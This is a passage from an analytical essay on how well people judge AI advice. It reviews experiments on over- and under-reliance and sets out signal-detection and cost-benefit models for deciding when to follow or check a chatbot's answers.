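Lehner and colleagues then suppose that the user can partly tell right advice from wrong. If she accepts 70 percent of right advice and 30 percent of wrong advice, her accuracy rises to about 66 percent, which is better than working alone but worse than accepting all the advice. If the aid is right only 55 percent of the time, and she accepts 90 percent of its right advice and 10 percent of its wrong advice, her accuracy is 68 percent, higher than either she or the aid achieves alone. Lehner and colleagues think we should assume that a user lacks this ability unless there is strong reason to think otherwise, since she would have to spot the errors of an aid that is better at the task than she is. That may be too pessimistic. A person who is worse than an AI overall can still have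 information it lacks, such as that her local station is closed this week.

In some experiments, picking and choosing when to follow advice lowered people's scores. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which participants had to say which of three baseball players had won an award in each of 19 years. The researchers told them that always choosing the player whose team had finished highest would be right about 75 percent of the time. People who knew more about baseball used the rule less, were more confident and did significantly worse than people who knew little. In Sieck and Arkes's own experiments, participants predicted whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide and could look at the output of an equation that was right 77 percent of the time.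 They seldom looked, and did worse than the equation.

### The person's own accuracy

In the break-even condition, *p* is the AI's accuracy when it disagrees with the person, which can be very different from its overall accuracy. If an AI is right on 70 percent of all questions, its accuracy in disagreements depends on how accurate the person is.

Let *m* be the AI's overall accuracy and *q* the person's. If their errors are independent and each question has two options, the AI is right and the person wrong in *m*(1 − *q*) of all cases, and the reverse holds in *q*(1 − *m*) of them. So

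*p* = *m*(1 − *q*) / [*m*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *m*)]

With *m* at 70 percent, this gives:

| Person's accuracy | AI's accuracy when they disagree | Best policy for someone who cannot discriminate | Resulting adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | Always follow | 100% |
| 60% | 61% | Always follow | 100% |
| 70% | 50% | Makes no difference | 58% to 100% |
| 80% | 37% | Never follow | 62% |
| 90% | 21% | Never follow | 66% |

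The example of 100 disagreements therefore fits an AI that is right 70 percent of the time overall only if the person is no better than a coin toss. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time does better by ignoring the AI. If she never changes an answer, her adoption rate is still 66 percent, because the rate counts every case where she and the AI agree.

People and AI systems tend to find some of the same questions hard, so their errors are seldom independent. This changes the percentages but not which of them to follow. However much their errors overlap, the share of questions only the AI gets right minus the share only the person gets right is exactly *m* − *q*. On two-option questions, the one that is more accurate overall is therefore right in most disagreements.

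Knowing when one is likely to be wrong can also help. Lehner and colleagues consider a user who doesn't know when the aid fails but can predict correctly 70 percent of the time whether she would get a question right herself. She answers alone when she expects to succeed and otherwise takes the aid's advice. If she is right 60 percent of the time and the aid 70 percent, as before, she gets about 74 percent right this way, more than either would alone. They assume that deciding whether to use the aid takes her no time and that its errors are unrelated to hers. A traveller could use the same strategy by trusting herself on her daily commute and the chatbot everywhere else.

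### Sensitivity and bias

The rates *h* and *f* both depend on how well a person tells right advice from wrong and how readily she accepts advice in general. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these two factors. It assumes that each suggestion gives her an impression of how sound it is. Right suggestions seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sounder than some right ones. She follows a suggestion if it seems sounder than some cutoff.

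Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression of right advice and that of wrong advice. Bias, written *c*, depends on where she puts the cutoff. *Beyond AI advice* calculates them for AI advice as

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that she follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative *c* means that she is generally ready to accept advice, and a positive *c* that she is generally reluctant.

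The person who follows 70 suggestions at random has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of about −0.5. The person who follows 53 right and 17 wrong suggestions has a *d′* of about 0.5 and a *c* of about −0.4. They are almost equally ready to accept advice (*c*), but the second person is better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (*d′*).

"Bias" sounds like a fault, but some bias is usually the best policy. *Beyond AI advice* shows that a neutral cutoff is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, that people should be readier to accept when the AI is better, and that they should be more reluctant when it is worse. In the standard model, where both kinds of impression follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff is the point at which the advice is as likely to be right as wrong. This gives

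best *c* = −ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / *d′*

For the 100 disagreements in which the AI is right on 70, we can then compare the best adoption rate at each level of sensitivity with a rate fixed at 70 percent:

| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Best adoption rate | Correct answers at that rate | Correct answers at a 70% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70.0 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| 1 | 83% | 74.7 | 73.1 |
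| 2 | 73% | 86.1 | 85.9 |
| 3 | 71% | 94.0 | 94.0 |

The best adoption rate falls towards 70 percent only as sensitivity (*d′*) becomes very high. Someone with little sensitivity who follows the AI 70 percent of the time loses between 5 and 12 correct answers in 100. Someone who follows 70 percent of the advice needs a *d′* of about 0.8 just to score as well as someone who follows all of it.

A modest ability to tell right advice from wrong adds very little here. With a *d′* of 0.5, a person who uses that ability as well as possible gains less than half a correct answer in 100 over following all the advice. If the AI were right in only half of the disagreements, the same sensitivity would add about 10 correct answers in 100. Being selective helps most when the person and the AI are about equally accurate.

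### Two ways to lose

Guo and colleagues measure separately how much people lose by following an AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. They compare people's results with three scores that an ideally rational decision-maker would get:

- The rational baseline is the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer.
- The rational benchmark is the score from choosing between the two answers case by case, making the best use of everything the person can see.
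- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score available to someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but who picks the best cases in which to do so.

Reliance loss is the gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark. Discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the rational benchmark, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources instead of using only the better one.

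Suppose 20 of the 100 disagreements concern Sundays with engineering works, and the chatbot is right on only 6 of those but on 64 of the other 80. Always following it gives the rational baseline of 70. A rational traveller would follow it on the 80 ordinary questions and reject its advice on the 20 Sunday ones, which gives a benchmark of 64 + 14 = 78. Her reliance level would be 80 percent, even though the chatbot's accuracy is 70 percent.

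The traveller who follows 70 suggestions at random gets 58 right. Her best way to follow exactly 70 would be to reject 10 ordinary suggestions and all 20 Sunday ones, which would get her 56 + 2 + 14 = 72 right on average. Her reliance loss is therefore 78 − 72 = 6 answers and her discrimination loss is 72 − 58 = 14. Divided by the possible gain of 8, these become 0.75 and 1.75. She follows the chatbot somewhat too rarely, but most of her loss comes from rejecting the wrong suggestions.

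Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was so much better than the participants that a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also considering the human judgements. In nearly every condition, participants did worse than if they had always followed the AI. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone. *Beyond AI advice* gives the accuracies as 87 percent for the AI and 51 percent for people working alone, and finds that participants would have done better by taking more advice.

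Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the right level without helping people see when the AI was wrong.

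The third experiment, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), shows most clearly why the distinction matters. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement. The explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI.

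Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores very little. The mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark, so participants could have scored almost as well as possible while following the AI just as often, if they had followed it on the right questions. Nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss. This makes sense when a person and an AI are similarly accurate, because in many disagreements it hardly matters on average whose answer the person takes. Warning these participants to trust the AI less would therefore have addressed the smaller problem.

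The discrimination loss is important, but its size is less certain. To estimate what a rational decision-maker could have achieved, Guo and colleagues treated each experiment's results as if they showed exactly when the AI would be right. Participants didn't have that information, so some of their errors may have been impossible to foresee. Guo and colleagues' conclusions also held under a more cautious benchmark that grouped similar cases together. Even so, discrimination loss doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves, and these problems would need different remedies.

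## Do people follow right advice more often than wrong advice?

People follow right advice more often than wrong advice, but often not by much. In recent experiments with a chatbot, people accepted most of its answers, right or wrong. In older experiments, mostly with simpler systems, people rejected most of the advice that contradicted them, and again whether the advice was right made only a modest difference. Players in a quiz tournament were much more selective, probably because they usually knew when they had no good answer of their own.

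### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 had GPT-4o in a chat window next to each puzzle. Those with the chatbot could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, picked at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. Either way, it sounded confident and added a short explanation.

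People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Across all puzzles, including those on which they never opened the chatbot, people who had it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong.

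Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Even so, people with the faulty chatbot averaged about 51 percent accuracy on the puzzles, some five points higher than people working alone, because the chatbot was right about half the time. If people had behaved the same way regardless of how often it was wrong, it would have had to be wrong on nearly two thirds of the puzzles before their accuracy fell below that of people working alone.

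The term "surrender" also assumes that people put little thought into their answers, which the experiments did not measure. Across all three experiments, people followed the chatbot in 73.2 percent of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave count all of these as surrender. But someone who works through the puzzle, makes the usual mistake and then finds that the chatbot agrees has not surrendered. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that does better on average can be the best policy.

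The chatbot also raised people's confidence, which averaged 77.0 percent among those who had it and 65.3 percent among those who didn't. People who happened to get more faulty puzzles were not reliably less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related finding that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy.

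### Time pressure, pay and feedback

Two further experiments varied the conditions. In one, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the other, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table gives the share of answers people followed after opening the chatbot, and the sensitivity (*d′*) that follows from these shares by the formula in the previous section:

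| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

Participants in the first experiment, which supplies the best-known figures, distinguished right advice from wrong better than the two comparable groups in the later experiments did. So 0.6 may overestimate how well people tell this chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when they have no special reason to try.

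The time limit lowered accuracy from 51.9 to 38.9 percent on puzzles where the chatbot was available. It did not reliably change how selectively people followed advice, and the negative *d′* in the table could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may also partly explain why people followed right advice less often.

The bonus and feedback had a much larger effect on selectivity. People who had them rejected 42.3 percent of wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for people who didn't. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they were not simply more suspicious of the chatbot. One likely reason is that they worked harder on the puzzles themselves, and so more often had a right answer to compare with a wrong suggestion. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, the group with the bonus and feedback was right 64.2 percent of the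 time, and the other group 42.4 percent.

Even these people solved only 45.5 percent of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to give bad advice, compared with 64.2 percent without it. Because they got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show which made them more selective.

### Ten older datasets

People look far more stubborn in *Beyond AI advice*, which combines ten datasets of 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. Some participants were doctors diagnosing skin cancer or examining video from colonoscopies. Others looked for faked videos or sorted book and beer reviews into positive and negative. The analysis also includes the hotel-review and re-arrest experiments from the previous section. Nearly all the advice came from classifiers, programs that assign each case to a category, rather than chatbots. The one exception was ChatGPT 3.5's fact-checks of news headlines, only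 52 percent of which were right if "unsure" counts as wrong.

The AI systems were right in 77 percent of all cases and disagreed with the person in about a third. When they disagreed, people adopted right advice 34 percent of the time and wrong advice about 20 percent of the time. That gives a *d′* of about 0.4.

The AI was right in roughly 62 percent of the disagreements, so people's reluctance to take its advice made them less accurate. If we treat every question as having two options, people who adopt 34 percent of right advice and 20 percent of wrong advice are right in about 52 percent of disagreements. They would be right in 62 percent if they always took the AI's advice. People here made more errors by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice.

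To judge how much people gained from considering the advice, the researchers in the same analysis used the recorded answers to simulate a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of cases where it was right and 53 percent of cases where it was wrong, which is a *d′* of about 0.5. So people who weighed the advice against their own view were no better at telling right from wrong than people who had never seen it. They were just much more likely to keep the first answer, which was their own. Using a second person was more accurate than showing the advice to the first person in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

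The rates of 34 and 20 percent are approximate. In four of the ten datasets, different people judged the cases with and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer how many would have switched. The doctors judging colonoscopy videos watched them again at least two weeks later, and some may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

### Similar discrimination, different readiness

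People in the first chatbot experiment and the older datasets were about equally poor at telling good advice from bad (*d′* was 0.6 and 0.4, respectively). But those in the chatbot experiment accepted most of the advice (bias *c* of about −1.1), while those in the older datasets rejected most of it (*c* of about +0.6).

The comparison is rough because the older figures cover only cases where people initially disagreed with the advice, while Shaw and Nave's cover every puzzle on which people opened the chatbot. Some people will have had the chatbot's answer in mind before they asked, which raises both of Shaw and Nave's rates. It probably raises the rate for wrong answers more, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues that used 150 puzzles of this type. People gave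 the right answer 38 percent of the time and the tempting wrong answer 55 percent of the time, so almost nine in ten of their errors were the tempting answer.

Suppose the people who opened Shaw and Nave's chatbot were exactly as good at the puzzles as those who worked alone, and nine in ten of their errors were also the tempting answer. They would then have agreed in advance with about 46 percent of its right answers and 49 percent of its wrong ones. If everyone who agreed kept their answer, the rates in disagreements alone are

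right advice: (92.7 − 45.8) / 54.2 ≈ 87 percent

wrong advice: (79.8 − 48.8) / 51.2 ≈ 61 percent

These give a *d′* of about 0.8. If that is right, people would still have been much more willing to accept advice than people in the older studies were, but somewhat better at judging it than the raw figures suggest. The estimate could easily be off, because people who open a chatbot are probably less sure of their answer than people who don't.

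None of these experiments shows why readiness to follow advice differs so much. Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to ask, so they presumably wanted an answer. Many participants in the older studies had already committed to a judgement, and then received advice whether they wanted it or not. Some were also specialists working in their own field. A chatbot's fluent explanation may be more persuasive than a classifier's label, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to that.

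### Knowing when you don't know

People can be much more selective than this. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On the relevant questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 percent. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4 percent of the time. Even someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have reached only 77.6 percent.

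Teams seldom mishandled the advice. They missed available help in 3.9 percent of cases where they started with a wrong answer, and were misled in 1.7 percent of cases where they started with a right one. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the more common error.

The conclusion depends on which cases one counts. The 1.7 percent figure covers cases where an AI agreed with the team's right answer, and a team is unlikely to abandon an answer with that support. In the 62 cases where neither AI backed the team's right answer, the team gave it up 12.9 percent of the time. When neither AI backed the team's wrong answer, the team missed help only 2.0 percent of the time. Players were still very good at telling the two situations apart. Without AI support for their answer, they were more likely to be misled than to miss help, though 62 cases is a small sample.

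Their skill seems to have come mostly from knowing when they didn't know. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or lacked confidence in it, and it then adopted an AI's answer 96.3 percent of the time. Unsure teams missed help in 1.1 percent of cases, compared with 16.9 percent for teams that were confident but mistaken. Quiz players usually notice when they can't name a composer, but people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong don't notice that they need help, because the wrong answer feels right.

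Agreement from an AI could also mislead teams. In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and the team did not take the right answer 64.5 percent of the time. Players also tended to prefer explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated the question's wording, though neither feature was a good indicator of whether the answer was right. Another AI model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question was a better indicator, but it did little to predict which explanation the players chose.

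A small experiment links confidence and reliance more directly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81.8 percent of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9 percent of the time when it was 5.

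This is sensible if confident answers are more often right than hesitant ones. But as Cohen and colleagues point out, resisting advice helps only when the advice is wrong, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the students relied on the AI well. The students had read that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time. The percentages in the paper imply that it was right in only 108 of the 206 disagreements (52 percent), and that the students adopted its answer in 70 of those 108. In two larger experiments by the same group, the AI was right on six out of ten questions, and people corrected fewer than half of its errors regardless of how it presented its answers.

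Confidence is a good guide only for people who judge their own ability accurately. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs and state how likely it was that each person was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. They knew the AI was better than the average person but not as good as the best, and they got no feedback. The researchers measured how well participants knew their own ability by comparing their stated confidence with their accuracy on photographs without AI help.

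The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from about 65.5 percent, but 68 percent of those who had it would have done better by following it every time. Of the people working alone, 79.5 percent overestimated their ability at the task. Among people of equal ability, those whose self-assessments were one standard deviation more accurate gained an extra 1.4 points from the AI, about a fifth of the average benefit. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

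When people misjudged their own ability, the less confident lost more on photographs where the AI was wrong, and the more confident lost more where it was right. Caplin and colleagues did not assign people to be more or less self-aware, so some other trait could explain these differences. Still, the differences are what one would expect if people decide whether to take advice partly by judging how likely they are to be right without it.

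### Did the chatbot's users over-trust it?

Shaw and Nave's participants accepted four fifths of the wrong answers they saw. This was probably over-trust in a narrow sense, because the chatbot was right only half the time and anyone who thought it as good as usual was overestimating it. But the same belief would have been correct in almost any other setting. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* cites results in which ChatGPT-4 answered 96 percent of such puzzles correctly and almost never gave the tempting wrong answer. Participants who had used a similar chatbot before had good reason to expect right answers, and they could not see the instructions that made this one fail.

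Take someone who is used to an AI that is right 95 percent of the time and who solves 46 percent of such puzzles alone. Assume that her errors and the AI's are independent, and consider only clear disagreements, in which one of the two is right. By the formula in the previous section, she should expect the AI to be right in

(0.95 × 0.54) / (0.95 × 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.05) ≈ 96 percent

of them. For an AI that is right half the time, as it was in the experiment, the figure is

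(0.50 × 0.54) / (0.50 × 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.50) = 54 percent.

Under the first expectation, it makes sense for people to defer when they have nothing better to go on than their own usual record, while under the second it hardly matters whose answer they take. Deferring can therefore be good judgement where chatbots are reliable and a harmful habit in the laboratory. We can't tell from the rate at which people followed wrong answers which of these conditions they had reason to expect.

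Participants also had little chance to learn how accurate the chatbot was. The first experiment had seven puzzles, the chatbot was wrong on about half of them, and participants opened it about half the time, so a typical participant saw about two wrong answers and two right ones. Suppose she started out thinking there was a 1 percent chance that the chatbot was right only half the time, and a 99 percent chance that it was right 95 percent of the time. Even if she recognised both errors, by the end she should have thought there was only about a 22 percent chance that it was right half the time. Shaw and Nave argue that if people defer to the AI based on how accurate they think it is, feedback should make them defer less. It did, and there is no reason to expect deference to disappear after so few puzzles.

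People could have noticed individual errors, whatever they believed about chatbots in general. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not the $1.10 stated in the problem. A person who has done this sum no longer has a 46 percent chance of being right. If she is now right 99 times in 100, even an AI with 95 percent accuracy will be right in only about 16 percent of the cases where it contradicts her. Past experience with chatbots can excuse a failure to check, but it doesn't justify preferring the chatbot's answer after checking.

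In the third experiment, participants who had a bonus and feedback rejected about twice as many errors as participants usually did, so the reply is right that many of the mistakes were avoidable. But that doesn't mean avoiding them was worth the effort. A participant who earns nothing extra for a correct answer, and who expects the chatbot to be right in 96 percent of disagreements, would have to check about 25 disagreements to find one error.

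## Do low stakes make it reasonable to accept advice unchecked?

Low stakes often make it reasonable to accept advice unchecked, because checking takes time or money that may outweigh the harm it would prevent. But low stakes alone are not enough, since many low-stakes questions take only seconds to check. The argument also depends on people having a fair idea of how often the AI is right, and they can be badly mistaken about that. It is harder to say whether many reasonable acceptances can add up to harm, and much of the evidence is indirect.

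### When checking pays

Let *p* be the chance that a piece of advice is right, *r* the chance that a check catches and repairs an error, *L* the loss from following wrong advice, and *c* the checking cost. (The letters *r* and *c* had other meanings in earlier formulas.) Checking pays only if

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the advice is right 90 percent of the time, a check repairs 80 percent of errors, and each check costs £1. A hundred checks cost £100 and prevent about 8 losses, so checking saves money only if each loss is above £12.50. That threshold falls to about £4.20 if the advice is right 70 percent of the time and rises to £125 if it is right 99 percent of the time.

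A traveller choosing between two trains could lose half an hour if the chatbot's advice is wrong, and she can check the timetable in two minutes. If the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time and her check repairs 80 percent of errors, checking saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes on average. This is slightly more than the two minutes it takes, so checking is barely worthwhile even though little is at stake. If the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, the average saving falls to 1.2 minutes and checking is not worthwhile. For a restaurant that she can judge only by eating there, a check would repair almost no errors, so it isn't worth making.

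The rule assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject good advice. If checking makes her reject 5 percent of correct suggestions, and each rejection loses her as much as accepting a wrong one, the £12.50 threshold rises to almost £29. Above about 9 percent, checking does more harm than good whatever the stakes.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops a fuller model of employees who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. An employee who finds an error has to redo the task and may fail at it, which makes checking less attractive than the simple rule suggests. Nobody in the model is biased or misinformed, yet a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can change which option an employee chooses. Skipping the check can also be best for the employee but bad for the employer, who loses more from a mistake.

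The same conflict can arise in everyday decisions. If the traveller is choosing for herself and three friends, a wrong answer wastes half an hour of her time but two hours of the group's combined time. If the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, a check that takes two minutes saves her 1.2 minutes on average and saves the group 4.8.

### Do people weigh effort against reward?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to AI advice. Earlier experiments had found that people followed wrong advice just as often when the AI explained itself as without an explanation, and some researchers blamed fixed habits of thought. The paper proposes instead that people decide whether to engage with a task by weighing the effort against the benefit. On this account, people have no reason to check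 an explanation if checking it takes as much work as doing the task themselves.

They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find a maze's correct exit while a simulated AI suggested one. People followed wrong suggestions more often when the mazes were harder. Highlighting the AI's route made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes. In hard mazes, where tracing a route is far less work than finding one, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the route was highlighted. Writing the route as a list of turns helped less. In one group of 15 people, the display turned the route blue from the point where it went through a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion.

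In a further experiment, each of 114 people solved some hard mazes for 1 cent per maze and others for 50 cents. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher, but the highlighted route had a larger effect than the fifty-fold increase in pay. When checking is hard, making it easier may therefore reduce over-reliance more than raising the stakes does.

These results show that people respond to effort and rewards in the expected direction, but not that they check as often as they should. Mazes are also unusually well suited to checking, because anyone who traces the route can be certain whether it works. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that their explanations were perfect and that some participants enjoyed the mazes, which would have made checking feel like less effort.

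Raising the stakes seems to help less when people can't tell whether the advice is right. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose a made-up bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures. For one group, the disease was mild and accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus. For the other, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, with a higher accuracy target. The AI was right on 28 of 40 pictures. The higher-stakes group took longer to decide but was wrong more often when the AI was wrong.

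Following the AI every time would have earned part of the smaller bonus and none of the larger one, so the second group had no financial reason to defer more. Johnson suggests that the pictures left people unsure of their own judgement, and that pressure then led them to rely more on the AI. In the rule's terms, *L* went up but *r* was low, so the extra effort achieved little. The sample is small and the two groups had different targets as well as different stakes, so the result casts doubt on the cost-benefit account but doesn't refute it.

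People describe their own checking in terms close to the rule. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, and 51 percent said they do so selectively. A quarter said they decide whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, and when it lay outside their own knowledge. It is hard to believe that 38 percent always verify, given how many wrong answers people accept in experiments.

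Selective checking also works only if people can guess which answers need it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's plain answers did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. With one of the tested displays of the AI's uncertainty, people averaged about twice as many web searches when the answer was wrong (0.34) as when it was right (0.16).

Checks that take less effort can also be less reliable. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify an AI's answers about a document. AI-written explanations made checking more efficient without lowering overall accuracy, but also led people to rely on the answers more and miss errors.

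### When nobody says "I don't know"

A person who doubts advice and doesn't want to check it can sometimes decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied that option in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, and an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong.

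In the first experiment, people answered "I don't know" to 36 percent of the questions without the AI and 6 percent when they could consult it. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers. There, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 percent.

The other three experiments put money at stake for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last of them, the AI's answer appeared automatically, whether people wanted it or not:

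| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, automatic advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

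People with the AI attempted almost every question but got fewer right than people without it. Since access to the AI was assigned at random, the advice must have led some people to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

Having money at stake improved the results of people with the AI, but they still did far worse than people without it. When people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less often, on average for 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the third experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth. They also gave more right answers. This fits the cost-benefit account, as does Shaw and Nave's finding that people rejected more wrong answers when they had a bonus and feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no sign of this. The stakes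 were small, though, and larger ones might have had more effect.

In the fourth experiment, we estimate that people with money at stake lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it, assuming every attempted answer that wasn't right lost 10 cents. Looking up a film detail might not have been worth 10 cents, but people could decline to answer without losing any money.

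Yet people who attempted these questions may have been acting sensibly on a false belief that they were probably right. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, it makes sense to answer whenever one is more likely to be right than wrong. The third experiment also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people without the AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28 percent of their answers right, while people with the AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10 percent right. With both the AI and money at stake, average confidence was 73.5 and 17 percent of answers were right. The AI made people more confident but less accurate, so the main fault was probably over-trust, not carelessness about the stakes.

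The checking rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. Under the earlier assumptions, someone who thinks an AI is right nine times in ten will check only when the loss is above £12.50. If the AI is right only one time in ten, they should check whenever the loss is above about £1.40.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But these participants, like Shaw and Nave's, could not know that the AI would fail. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. With a model like those, the same readiness to answer might have raised people's scores.

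Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong can show what happens when an AI fails and how far money limits the damage, but not how often this happens in ordinary use or whether accepting AI answers is a bad policy overall. They also can't measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, since hardly any of the advice was right. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the AI is usually right.

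### Adding up many small decisions

If a check isn't worth making on one decision, repeating the decision many times doesn't make it worthwhile, because checking costs add up along with the losses. Suppose there are 1,000 decisions with £5 at stake in each, and each check costs £1, as before. Someone who accepts all the advice loses £5 on each of the 100 decisions where it is wrong, or £500. Someone who checks everything spends £1,000 on checks and still loses £100 on the 20 errors they miss.

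This holds as long as accepting advice on one decision doesn't affect later decisions or anyone else's. That condition could fail if many people share the same errors, if people lose skills they need or carry the habit into serious decisions, or if someone slants the advice for their own benefit.

### Errors that many people share

If a chatbot sends a thousand people to a dull restaurant, each of them has one disappointing dinner. A thousand chatbots making unrelated mistakes would do just as much harm on average. Shared errors are worse only when losses grow faster than the number of people affected, as when everyone crowds onto the same recommended train, or when a group relies on its members' mistakes cancelling out.

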